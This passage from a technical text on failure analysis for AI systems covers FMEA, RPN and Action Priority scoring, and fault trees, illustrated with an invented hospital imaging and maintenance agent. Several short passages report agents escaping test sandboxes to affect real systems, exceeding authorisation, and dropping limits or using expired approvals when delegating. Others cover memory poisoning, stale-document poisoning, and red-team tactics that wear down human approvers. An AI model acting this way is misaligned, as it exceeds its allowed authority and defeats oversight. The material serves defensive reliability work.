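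A correct result can count as a failure too. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, agents for a vendor and a client agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also counts a correct answer from invented premises as a failure, and counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and asks a person. A team that scores only final answers would misclassify both of these reasoning cases.

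### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to these systems by sorting failures into four levels. Level 1 covers technical components, such as the model, the retrieval software and the servers. Level 2 covers the operating loop, which can fail even when each output looks plausible. Level 3 covers the agent's conduct, including breaches of authorisation, honesty or privacy. Level 4 covers networks of agents and their governance, including errors that agents built on the same model tend to share.

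Their AI-FMEA gives causes, signals and controls for twelve general failure modes. The table applies four of them to the maintenance agent.

| Level | Failure mode | Cause | Observable signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Component | The model misreads error codes from a new scanner | The hospital bought a type that the team never tested | Wrong answers to test questions about the new codes | Send questions about that scanner to a person until the agent passes a new test |
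| 2. Operating loop | The agent keeps recommending a workaround for a fault that engineers have repaired | Saved notes never expire | The same outdated statement recurs across sessions | Give each note an expiry date and check it against the repair log |
| 3. Conduct | The agent restarts a scanner that is in use | Its account can control every scanner | The command's target differs from the one on the work order | A separate program blocks commands that don't match the work order |
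| 4. Network | One agent's summary omits a warning that another agent needs | Agents pass on free-form summaries | The warning is in the manual but not in the message | Send the original passage with the summary |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. The analyst asks at level 2 whether the loop ran its checks and stopped when it should, and at level 3 whether the resulting actions stayed within the agent's authority. An agent that runs every check and stops on time can still use a password it had no permission to use.

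One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues discuss cybersecurity tests in which agents escaped their test environment and affected real systems. They assign the discovery of a way out to level 1, continuing past the intended boundary to level 2, the unauthorised effects to level 3 and weak oversight of the test to level 4. The level 1 entry is debatable, since the test environment arguably failed rather than the agent. Many rows in their table span two or more levels, so it isn't worth arguing for long about where a failure belongs.

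The levels are most useful as a reminder to look beyond the model. It is unknown whether they help analysts find more failures, because none of the paper's three case studies tests the AI-FMEA itself.

### Lists built from records of failure

Other researchers have built their lists from records, and their results depend heavily on the kind of record. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, used bug reports and code fixes from 40 open-source agent projects. From the 13,602 items left after filtering, they drew a random sample of 385, keeping the proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications. They read each sampled item and developed their categories from the reading rather than in advance, which gave them 34 types of fault, in the software engineering sense.

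The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data format, where one component produces data that the next can't interpret. Changes in outside software that the project depends on accounted for 21.9%, difficulty keeping stored state consistent for 14.1%, and changes in the interface to the model for 11.6%. In one case, an update to OpenAI's client software dropped support for a timeout setting that Microsoft's AutoGen framework still used, and the agents' requests failed.

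Strange behaviour by the agent itself, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role, made up only 6.8% of the symptoms. This is partly because the symptoms came from bug trackers, where a plausible wrong answer may never be reported. The sample also contains 234 faults from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered, but some wanted more on coordination between agents.

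*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of coordination failures derived from transcripts of agent teams. Six experts studied 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 failure modes. Three of them then labelled 15 transcripts independently, refining the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of 1,642 transcripts, but its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

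| Category | Share of failures | Most frequent modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

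The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures, not the chance that a run will fail in a particular way. Entering 15.7% in a worksheet as the probability of repetition would be a mistake. The models, mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may produce a different mix.

The most frequent failures aren't necessarily the most important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to investigative agents that use three newer models. For all three, incorrect verification was the failure whose frequency differed most between failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Cemri and colleagues also had some success in fixing verification. ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, produced a chess program that compiled but had bugs because no agent had tested it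 against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's overall objective raised ChatDev's success on programming tasks by 15.6% with the same underlying model.

Weak checking persists in newer systems. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which agents worked for different people or organisations. They found 20 failure modes. No agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some repeated calculations. Because the group relied on automated tagging and tested most models with only one type of agent software, it makes claims about which failures occur, but not how often.

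Bug trackers and transcripts record different parts of the same system. If a software library won't install, for example, the agent never starts, so there is no transcript to study. An analyst who wants the worksheet to cover both kinds of failure needs lists drawn from both sources.

### Lists built from expert judgement

Records can't include failures that haven't happened yet, and MAST's 14 modes don't include attacks. Experts can fill these gaps by asking what could go wrong. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* came from an FMEA of existing agents and ones the company expected to see. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems, began with failures from its tests, then refined the list with colleagues and interviewed outside developers (Microsoft, 2025).

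The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those that also occur in other AI systems. One entry is memory poisoning, in which an attacker inserts a malicious instruction into the agent's stored notes and the agent later retrieves and follows it.

A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reported that tests of deployed agents had confirmed some of the list's predictions and falsified others. It also added seven categories, including one in which a compromised agent exaggerates its permissions and the coordinating agent accepts the claim. The announcement gives no count of the confirmed or falsified predictions, so it's hard to judge how good the original list was.

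The red team most consistently exploited failures in human approval. Testers wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. This is good evidence that approval can fail under attack, but it doesn't show how often reviewers miss ordinary mistakes.

Severity scores in expert lists need the same caution. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, describes its ratings as its authors' illustrative judgements, which have not been empirically validated. A team that borrows such a list should still score the consequences for its own system.

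### A superseded procedure

Pan and colleagues briefly describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The hospital's agent can make the same mistake. For example, if a technician asks how often to clean a scanner's detector, the agent might answer every 60 days, based on an old procedure, when the revised one says every 30.

| Component | Specified function | What happens |
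|---|---|---|
| Document collection | Keep every procedure the hospital has used, for audits | It contains both versions |
| Retriever | Return the passage closest in meaning to the question | It returns the old version |
| Language model | Answer only from the retrieved passage | It answers "every 60 days" and cites the passage |
| Technician | Check the citation and follow the procedure | The citation is genuine, so the technician waits 60 days |

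Every component meets its specification. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a question can be almost equally similar to both versions of an amended policy, so the retriever has little basis for choosing the newer one. A test for invented statements would pass an answer drawn from the older version, because the retrieved passage supports it. Dirt builds up on the detector, and the resulting streak may hide a lesion from models A and B and from the physician.

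The collection must include old procedures because the auditors need them, so keeping them is not a failure. But no component is responsible for ensuring that a procedure is in force when the technician asks, so an analyst who checks each component against its specification will find nothing to enter. The analyst can find the gap by examining what passes from the collection to the retriever and then to the model, because the text of the procedure comes without any indication of whether it still applies.

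Language models can abandon correct answers after reading an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals of guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without a document and wrongly after seeing an outdated one. Outdated documents overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. When the prompt told the model to follow the document, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. Using a better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since GPT-5.5 knew most of the answers but still abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical ones.

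In the same study, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals, gave the models the same old document each time, and changed only the question's date, from before the reversal to after it. The models changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The hospital should therefore attach an explicit end date to each old procedure and pass it to the model, since a publication date alone may not help.

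A similar failure contributed to an outage at Amazon, where an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to user error rather than AI, and said its own systems had let the error spread too far. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a wider pattern of incidents, before someone removed the reference. The link between the wiki and the tool needs its own row in the analysis, regardless of who was to blame.

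### Adding interfaces, stored state and permissions

Listing failure modes by component works when an analyst can judge each part's function in isolation. The same command from an agent can be routine or dangerous, depending on what is in the agent's context and what its account can control. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that interactions can produce failures that no single component shows, so component checks can't replace checks of the whole system. One response is to use a different method, such as System Theoretic Process Analysis. Pan and colleagues instead keep the FMEA and extend it to interfaces, memory and conduct.

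Interfaces between stages are a good place to start looking for failure modes in a new system. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, planted errors in audit documents and ran an early-stage agent system 220 times. Their monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in the interfaces hid the difference. One of those defects appeared in every run. The test used synthetic documents and one system with known defects, so a mature system might behave differently.

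For each interface, the analyst applies the guide words to what crosses it. "Missing" might produce "the passage arrives without its end date", and "incorrect" might produce "the log records temperature in Fahrenheit but the agent processes it as Celsius". Ten components have 45 possible pairs, so the number of rows can grow quickly. An analyst can leave out pairs that exchange nothing, but should include those that communicate indirectly through a shared file or memory.

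Stored state includes saved notes, unfinished tasks and the context. Pan and colleagues recommend recording each item's source and authority, whether the agent may act on it and how to recover if it's wrong. For the note about a scanner workaround, the entry might read "written by the agent from a technician's message; advice only; expires after repair". Microsoft recommends validating every memory update externally and limiting which components can access the memory. It also warns that material introduced early in a session can bias later steps even though no single step looks suspicious.

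The table of failure modes needs rows for permissions because an agent can follow its instructions correctly and still have more authority than the task requires. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. The restriction has to operate outside the model, in software the agent can't override.

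Permissions can also change as agents delegate work. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents that dropped a price ceiling when they passed on a task, and others that acted on expired approvals. At the hospital, an engineer might authorise a restart of scanner 2 after 6 p.m., and the coordinating agent might tell another agent only that the restart is approved. The receiving agent could then restart the scanner at noon, during an examination. To prevent this, the scanner's control program should check the engineer's original authorisation, including the time limit, instead of relying on the message between the agents.

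## Tracing effects and ranking failure modes

A hospital that has listed its failure modes must then decide which to address first. The team traces each one to its consequences, scores it and sorts the list by score. Tracing mostly takes patience, but the scoring is harder to defend, and reliability engineers have criticised it since at least 2003.

### Filling in a row

The team writes one row for each pairing of a failure mode with a cause. The row for model A's missed lesion might read as follows, turned on its side to fit the page:

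| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Model A returns no detection for a visible lesion |
| Cause | Few faint lesions in the training labels |
| Local effect | An empty list from A |
| Effect on the next stage | Post-processing has only B's detections to merge |
| Final harm | The patient goes home without a diagnosis |
| Existing controls | Prevention: none. Detection: the physician reads every scan |
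| Scores | Occurrence 8, severity 9, detection 4 |
| RPN | 8 × 9 × 4 = 288 |
| Action | Relabel the faint lesions, retrain A and test it on faint lesions separately |
| Owner and deadline | Head of the data team, 31 March |
| Status | Open |

The analyst follows the effects one stage at a time, because jumping from "empty list" to "no diagnosis" would skip the merging step, where model B's detection could still lead to a diagnosis.

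Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, build each chain by writing down what every person and machine should do and then negating it. For example, a physicist planning a treatment should select the correct algorithm for calculating the radiation dose. The cause is selecting the wrong one, the failure mode is a plan that underestimates the dose to healthy organs, and the final harm is the side effects. To find the existing controls, they check which earlier steps could prevent the failure and which later ones could reveal it. They compiled 75 high-risk chains this way, and the normal treatment process could already prevent or detect about 71% of the failure modes.

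Severity rates the final harm, occurrence rates how often the cause produces the failure, and detection rates how likely the failure is to slip past the controls. The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three scores.

A recommended action needs an owner and a deadline. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary of the car industry's current FMEA handbook, also calls for the team to confirm that the action worked. The German car industry association (VDA) and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States publish the handbook jointly. Under its corrections, printed in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), a team whose failure mode harms several groups of people scores the severity for each group and uses the highest score. The corrections also specify that the priority does not change if the team takes no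 action.

### A published clinical example

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, worked through an imaging process much like the invented hospital's. A scanner takes an image, a model can mark the lesions, and physicians interpret the result and decide on the treatment. The scales come from Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, whose method (TG-100) is common in radiotherapy:

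| | Score of 1 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence (O) | Unlikely, less than 0.01% of the time | Inevitable, more than 5% of the time |
| Severity (S) | No effect | Catastrophic |
| Lack of detectability (D) | Less than a 0.01% chance of going undetected | More than a 20% chance of going undetected |

These are the main rows:

| Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
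| Faulty data transfer | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Faulty data transfer | Wrong data format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Incorrect model output | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Incorrect model output | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Incorrect model output | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Faulty data interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty data interpretation | Faulty model output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
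| Wrong treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |

A non-robust model can change its answer when the image changes slightly. Mercolli and colleagues added faint, carefully calculated noise to a liver scan, and a model that had done well in testing then outlined the liver badly. They expect ordinary variation between scans to cause such errors only occasionally, so occurrence gets a 3. Severity gets an 8 because a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment, and detection gets a 10 because they assume nobody would notice. The product is 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. A hardware failure is rare, mainly causes delay and is obvious, so its product is 1 × 5 × 1 = 5.

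The score of 3 for detecting improper input looks optimistic. Mercolli and colleagues expect the output to look wrong, but a model trained on adults can return an ordinary-looking list for a child's scan. A detection score of 9 would triple the RPN from 30 to 90.

They warn that the values "should not be used as a reference for a real FMEA", because the example is generic and the scores are often subjective. They also leave existing quality checks out of the first pass to avoid bias, while other teams count them from the start. Either choice can work, but worksheets that treat the checks differently are not comparable.

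The direction of the detection scale also needs checking. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes a detection score that rises as detection becomes more likely, yet still treats a high RPN as high risk. If Mercolli and colleagues had scored detection that way, the non-robust model would have scored 3 × 8 × 1 = 24 and the hardware failure 1 × 5 × 10 = 50, reversing their ranking. The column heading should therefore state whether 10 means detection is likely or unlikely.

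### Scoring the hospital's failure modes

The invented hospital sets its own occurrence scale. A score of 1 covers probabilities up to 0.05%, and the limit doubles with each further point, so 2 covers up to 0.1%, 3 up to 0.2% and 8 up to 6.4%. Severity is 9 in every row because each failure can leave a cancer untreated. The team scores detection by judgement, from 1 for a failure that someone is almost certain to notice to 10 for one that nobody would.

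| Failure mode | Probability | Detection control | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image artefact hides the lesion | 0.002 | The physician | 3 | 9 | 3 | 81 |
| Model A misses the lesion | 0.05 | The physician | 8 | 9 | 4 | 288 |
| Post-processing drops a true detection | 0.001 | The physician | 2 | 9 | 4 | 72 |

The artefact gets a 3 for detection because a streak across a scan is easy to see. The other two get a 4 because nothing in the list shows that a lesion is missing. Model B may find the lesion that A missed, but that wouldn't alert anyone to A's failure, so the team doesn't count B as a detection control. Model B has an identical row.

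Based on these scores, the team would spend its money on the models. The artefact's RPN is less than a third of the RPN for the model miss and barely above the RPN for the dropped detection, so the scanner would get little more than its routine cleaning. A fault tree can show whether this order still holds once failures combine, which an FMEA can't do because it considers each failure separately.

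### Objections to the risk priority number

The scores are ordinal, so a higher number means more of something, but the steps between numbers have no fixed size. In the hospital's table, a model miss is 25 times as likely as an artefact, yet its occurrence score of 8 is less than three times the artefact's 3. Multiplying such scores wrongly treats them as quantities.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the practical consequences, drawing on earlier work by Bowles. The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of those values can occur, and the highest value below 1,000 is 900. Many different risks also get the same RPN. For example, 24 combinations of scores produce an RPN of 72.

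Some of these ties matter. Quality Digest (2020) compares two equally common factory defects that both have an RPN of 240. Inspectors catch nearly all cases of the first before shipment, but one that escapes can kill a customer (S = 10, O = 8, D = 3). They catch few cases of the second, but it causes only minor annoyance (S = 3, O = 8, D = 10).

Small changes in scores can also reorder the list. Shebl and colleagues compare two failures that both have an RPN of 192. Raising the severity by one point increases the first RPN to 256 (from 3 × 8 × 8 to 4 × 8 × 8) but the second to only 216 (from 8 × 3 × 8 to 9 × 3 × 8). At the hospital, one more point for the occurrence of dropped detections would raise their RPN from 72 to 108 and put them above the artefact.

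Thresholds make this worse. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, published in September 2026, examined failure modes with an RPN of 100 or more, a cut-off chosen to keep the number manageable. At the hospital, the same cut-off would select only the model misses, but one more point for detection would raise the artefact's RPN to 108 and include it too. AIAG (2012) had already advised against such thresholds and against using the RPN as the main measure of risk, but the ML FMEA template that Schmitt and colleagues published in 2025 still has an RPN column.

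### The Action Priority tables

The car industry responded with the 2019 handbook, which replaced the RPN with Action Priority (AP) and revised the scoring tables (AIAG, 2019). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced AP.

The team still gives three scores but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying them. The table rates each combination High, Medium or Low, meaning that the team must, should or could act. For a High rating, the team can document why the current controls are acceptable instead of making a change, according to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, Kornek and Bert count 318 as High, 214 as Medium and 468 as Low.

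Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. This is the part of the table for severities of 9 and 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 7–10 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | High | High | High | Medium |
| 2–3 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The table separates the two factory defects that tied at 240, with the potentially fatal one rated High and the annoying one Medium. It also separates the rows that tied at 120 in the clinical example, where physicians' reliance on a faulty model output becomes High and human error becomes Low. The non-robust model drops to Medium despite having the largest RPN.

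Those clinical results are only an illustration, because the table is based on the handbook's own scoring scales. Kornek and Bert say that anyone using other scales should review the table first. They propose a weighted sum of the three scores, which is easier to adapt. It gives severity at least as much weight as occurrence, and occurrence at least as much as detection.

At the hospital, the model miss has a High AP, and the artefact and the dropped detection both have a Low AP. So the AP gives the same order as the RPN, and a severity of 9 doesn't guarantee attention. Quality Digest describes an older practice of looking at every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The AP is laxer in that respect.

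Kornek and Bert also simulated 10,000 failure modes and applied random improvements until each was acceptable. This took an average of 1.7 improvements per failure mode with the AP, compared with 3.6 with the RPN. The AP therefore saved work under their stopping rules, but we can't tell from the simulation whether patients would be any safer.

A more realistic comparison comes from Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored the same 63 failure modes. The group then selected the high-risk ones in two ways. One took every High or Medium AP. The other followed TG-100 and took the top quarter of RPNs plus anything with a severity of 8 or more. The results depended on how the group combined the nine sets of scores:

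| Combined score | Selected by AP | Selected by RPN or severity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each score | 8 | 24 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detection | 7 | 30 |
| Highest of each score | 38 | 30 |

Rangel and colleagues preferred the AP, partly because it took less than half the time and seemed less sensitive to differences between scorers. The time saving is useful, but the AP list ranged from 7 to 38 items, which is poor support for the claim about sensitivity. The other list varied less in length, partly because it was defined as the top quarter of 63 items, which is always 15 or 16.

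Their main analysis used the combination in the middle row. All seven failure modes that the AP selected were also on the longer list, but the AP left out 16 failure modes with a severity of 8 or more. One of these was the use of the wrong version of a treatment plan, which had a severity of 9 and an RPN of 72. A collision between parts of the treatment machine had the same RPN. Rangel and colleagues use this tie to criticise the RPN, but the AP selected neither failure, even though both were in the top quarter of RPNs.

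### Whether teams agree

Both methods depend on the scores, so it matters whether two teams would give the same ones. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two groups from teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each carried out its own FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results:

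| | Group 1 | Group 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The two groups also disagreed on which five failures were most important. This is only one comparison, but both groups worked for the same organisation and studied the same drugs, so they should have been more likely to agree than most teams.

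Shebl and colleagues later checked the results against the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, nine were of kinds neither group had listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. The groups also expected most failures to happen far more often than staff reported them. This is weak evidence against the scores, because staff report only a small fraction of incidents. But under-reporting can't explain why the groups failed to list omitted doses, since staff did report those.

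Newer studies suggest that raters find it especially hard to agree on detection scores. Rangel and colleagues discussed any failure mode on which the nine physicists' scores varied widely, and rewrote vague entries as concrete situations. Agreement improved, but detection remained the most disputed score. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the centres' equipment and procedures. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, a 2025 study, raters agreed less when the researchers included a second group. The researchers suggest that the medical physicists and radiation therapists may have understood the quality checks differently. They also note that the staff had treated only 15 patients with the new system. A hospital installing a new model will have similarly little experience to draw on.

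When scorers disagree, they commonly discuss the scores until they reach agreement. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different ways of combining scores can produce different priorities, and favoured consensus because it reveals disagreements. But an agreed score can also hide them. The 2026 analysis with the threshold of 100 recorded only the agreed scores, so a reader can't tell whether its two initial scorers differed by one point or by six. It's better to record the individual scores as well, and to rank the list again using the highest and lowest of them.

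Borrowing scores from published work doesn't solve the problem. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) collected 475 high-risk failure modes with RPNs, but warns against analysing the numbers because the studies used different scales and methods. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (2024) takes the more promising approach of estimating occurrence and detection from a clinic's own quality-control data.

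This evidence counts more against the numerical scores than against the team meetings. Shebl and colleagues still consider FMEA useful for getting different professions to discuss a process, and they recommend consulting audits and incident reports as well as the team's memory. They worry that teams will work to lower the RPN instead of protecting patients. FMEA also takes a lot of staff time, and Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a typical one in healthcare.

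### Scores for a learned component

Developers can score occurrence by counting a model's errors on test data, but the row for a missed lesion needs the miss rate rather than overall accuracy. *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) recommends counting test errors and gives the example that 94% accuracy means a failure rate of about 6%. That figure combines misses and false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a lesion, a model that never marks anything is 95% accurate but misses every lesion.

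The miss rate in turn depends on the mix of inputs. The detector described earlier misses 2% of ordinary lesions and 32% of unusual ones. Its occurrence score is 8 where 10% of cases are unusual. At a clinic where 30% are unusual, its miss rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 32% = 11%, which raises the score to 9 and the RPN from 288 to 324, though the model is the same. Listing ordinary and unusual lesions in separate rows is more informative. On the hospital's scale, ordinary lesions score 7 for occurrence and unusual ones score 10.

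Some occurrence scales count failures per day or month instead of per case. Kornek and Bert's department uses one on which a daily failure scores 8 and a monthly one scores 4. A model with a 5% miss rate would score 8 at a hospital that scans 20 patients with lesions a day and 4 at one that scans 20 a month, even though each of those patients faces the same risk.

Rangel and colleagues suggest a fourth score for how many people one failure affects, which the other three don't measure. Some radiotherapy failures harm a single patient, while others affect every patient treated until the next equipment check. For a machine-learning model, the score would distinguish a single corrupted scan from a labelling mistake that affects every patient with a faint lesion.

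Detection is the least reliable score. Ranjith says that AI failures are often silent and typically deserve a 6 to 10, while the hospital's team gave 3s and 4s because they relied on the physician to catch errors. Mercolli and colleagues make a similar assumption, giving the non-robust model a 10 for detection on its own but its faulty output a 2 once physicians interpret it. After drawing a fault tree, they suggest lowering the model's own detection score if the physicians' checks can stop its errors. Lowering it to 2 would cut the model's RPN from 240 to 48 without changing the model or measuring how many of its errors physicians catch.

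The hospital estimates that the physician misses one in ten of the lesions that the software missed. On Kornek and Bert's scale, a 10% chance of going undetected scores 7. Changing the score for dropped detections from 4 to 7 raises their RPN from 72 to 126 and moves their AP from Low to High. The one-in-ten figure is itself an assumption, which the hospital could test by taking old scans with confirmed lesions, removing the software's marks, mixing the scans into a normal reading session and counting how many lesions the physicians find.

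## Building a fault tree for the whole system

The hospital's FMEA scored each failure separately. A fault tree shows how the same failures combine to cause a missed lesion, and how often.

### From the top event to the basic events

The first step is to state the top event precisely. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get it wrong surprisingly often because they don't check it with the people who will use the result. They advise defining success first and then negating it. For example, if a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to run for 12 hours, the top event is that two pumps either fail to start or stop too early. The hospital's top event could be "the patient has a lesion and the physician's signed report does not mention it". "AI error" would be too vague, since it includes false alarms and leaves out the physician. The precise version also makes clear that the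 probability is for one patient with a lesion.

The analyst then identifies the immediate causes of the top event, working back one small step at a time. In one of the handbook's examples, component D should pass a signal to component E, but no signal arrives. The immediate cause is that D has no output. An analyst who skips to "D has no input" will overlook the case in which D receives a signal but fails to pass it on. Post-processing can fail in the same way in the hospital's system, so going straight from "the lesion is not on the list" to "both models missed it" leaves out the cases in which a model detects the lesion and post-processing discards it.

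Each set of immediate causes goes under an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The hospital's top gate is an AND because the software and the physician must both miss the lesion. The software's three ways of missing it go under an OR. The wording of events under an AND gate should show whether one affects another. "The physician fails to catch a lesion that the software missed" is better than "the physician makes an error", because an empty list may affect how carefully the physician looks.

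Stamatelatos and colleagues add two rules that prevent common mistakes. The analyst should fully define all the inputs to a gate before developing any of them further. The analyst should also assume no miracles. For example, if a wrong threshold discards faint detections, the analyst shouldn't assume that a second bug will raise their confidence scores enough to keep them.

For each component, the handbook distinguishes three kinds of fault, which make a useful checklist:

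- A primary fault happens under conditions the component is qualified for, as when model A misses a clear lesion on an ordinary adult scan.
- A secondary fault happens outside those conditions, as when model A receives a child's scan.
- A command fault comes from a wrong signal, as when preprocessing sends model A a nearly black image.

One of the handbook's ground rules is to leave out conditions that the designers never intended. This is reasonable for a pressure tank with a controlled supply but risky for a learned model, which will receive unfamiliar inputs in ordinary use and usually return a normal-looking answer.

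The analyst also has to decide where to stop. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) recommends stopping at component failures for which data are obtainable. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees go too deep than stop too soon. A valve has over a hundred parts, and an analyst who lists them all will need failure rates that nobody has. Similarly, the hospital can measure model A's miss rate on a test set, but not the failure rate of one of the model's internal weights. Going a level deeper is worthwhile if someone could act on the answer, for instance by cleaning a detector, or if two events might not be independent.

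### A published clinical tree

Mercolli and colleagues drew a fault tree for the imaging process they had analysed with an FMEA. Their top event is a wrong treatment, which can result from a wrong prescription or from wrong administration of the right one. On the prescription side, an AND gate joins a faulty output from the model with the physicians' failure to notice it. The output can be faulty because of the input or the model, so an OR gate joins those two causes.

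They regard AND gates as safety features, since several things must go wrong at once, and recommend starting quality checks at the OR gates. They also suggested lowering the model's detection score because there is an AND gate above it. They write that several barriers are generally better than one. A clinic could in principle concentrate all its checks on the physicians' decision, they add, but this would leave a single step between a model's error and the patient.

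The tree stops at "faulty input". According to a footnote, a thorough analysis would also cover at least some of the problems in data acquisition. These problems deserve more than a footnote because the physicians look at images from the same scanner. If the scanner spoils an image, the fault that misleads the model also makes the physicians' check less reliable, so the AND gate protects the patient less than it appears to in the tree.

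### One event in two branches

The hospital's tree includes the scanner. The letters stand for the five events in the original estimate:

- **Missed lesion** (AND)
  - The software's list omits the lesion (OR)
    - C: an artefact hides the lesion
    - Both models miss the lesion (AND)
      - A: model A misses it
      - B: model B misses it
    - P: post-processing drops a true detection
  - The physician does not find the lesion (OR)
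    - H: the physician overlooks a lesion that is visible in the image
    - C: an artefact hides the lesion

C appears twice because the streak that hides the lesion from the models also hides it from the physician.

In the algebra of fault trees, a plus sign means "or" and multiplication means "and", so the tree becomes

missed lesion = (C + AB + P)(H + C).

The first bracket covers the software and the second covers the physician. Multiplying them out gives six combinations: CH, CC, ABH, ABC, PH and PC. Two rules shorten this list. "C and C" is simply C, because requiring the same event twice adds nothing. Any longer combination that contains C is also unnecessary, because C alone already causes the miss. This removes CH, ABC and PC and leaves

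missed lesion = C + ABH + PH.

These are the minimal cut sets. The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds the results:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability | Missed lesions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.002 | 0.002 | 200 |
| ABH | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.00025 | 25 |
| PH | 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Total | | 0.00235 | 235 |

The original estimate was 55. The figures for the models and for post-processing haven't changed, but the artefact's has risen from 20 to 200, because the first calculation gave the physician a 90% chance of finding a lesion that the image doesn't show. The artefact alone now accounts for 85% of the total. (Stamatelatos and colleagues consider simple addition accurate enough for totals below 0.1. The exact figure here is 234.9.)

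The result reverses the priorities from the FMEA, which put the models first. Halving model A's miss rate would reduce the total from 235 to about 222, while halving the number of artefacts would reduce it to 135. The second model is still worth having, since the total would be 710 without it. But a third model could prevent at most 25 more missed lesions.

The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the streak. If physicians order a new scan when they see the streak, C alone is no longer enough to cause the failure, and the cut set becomes "C, and nobody orders a new scan". If they fail to order the new scan in 10% of cases, the total returns to 55. The original figure could therefore be right for a hospital that reliably repeats bad scans, but the hospital would have to show that it does.

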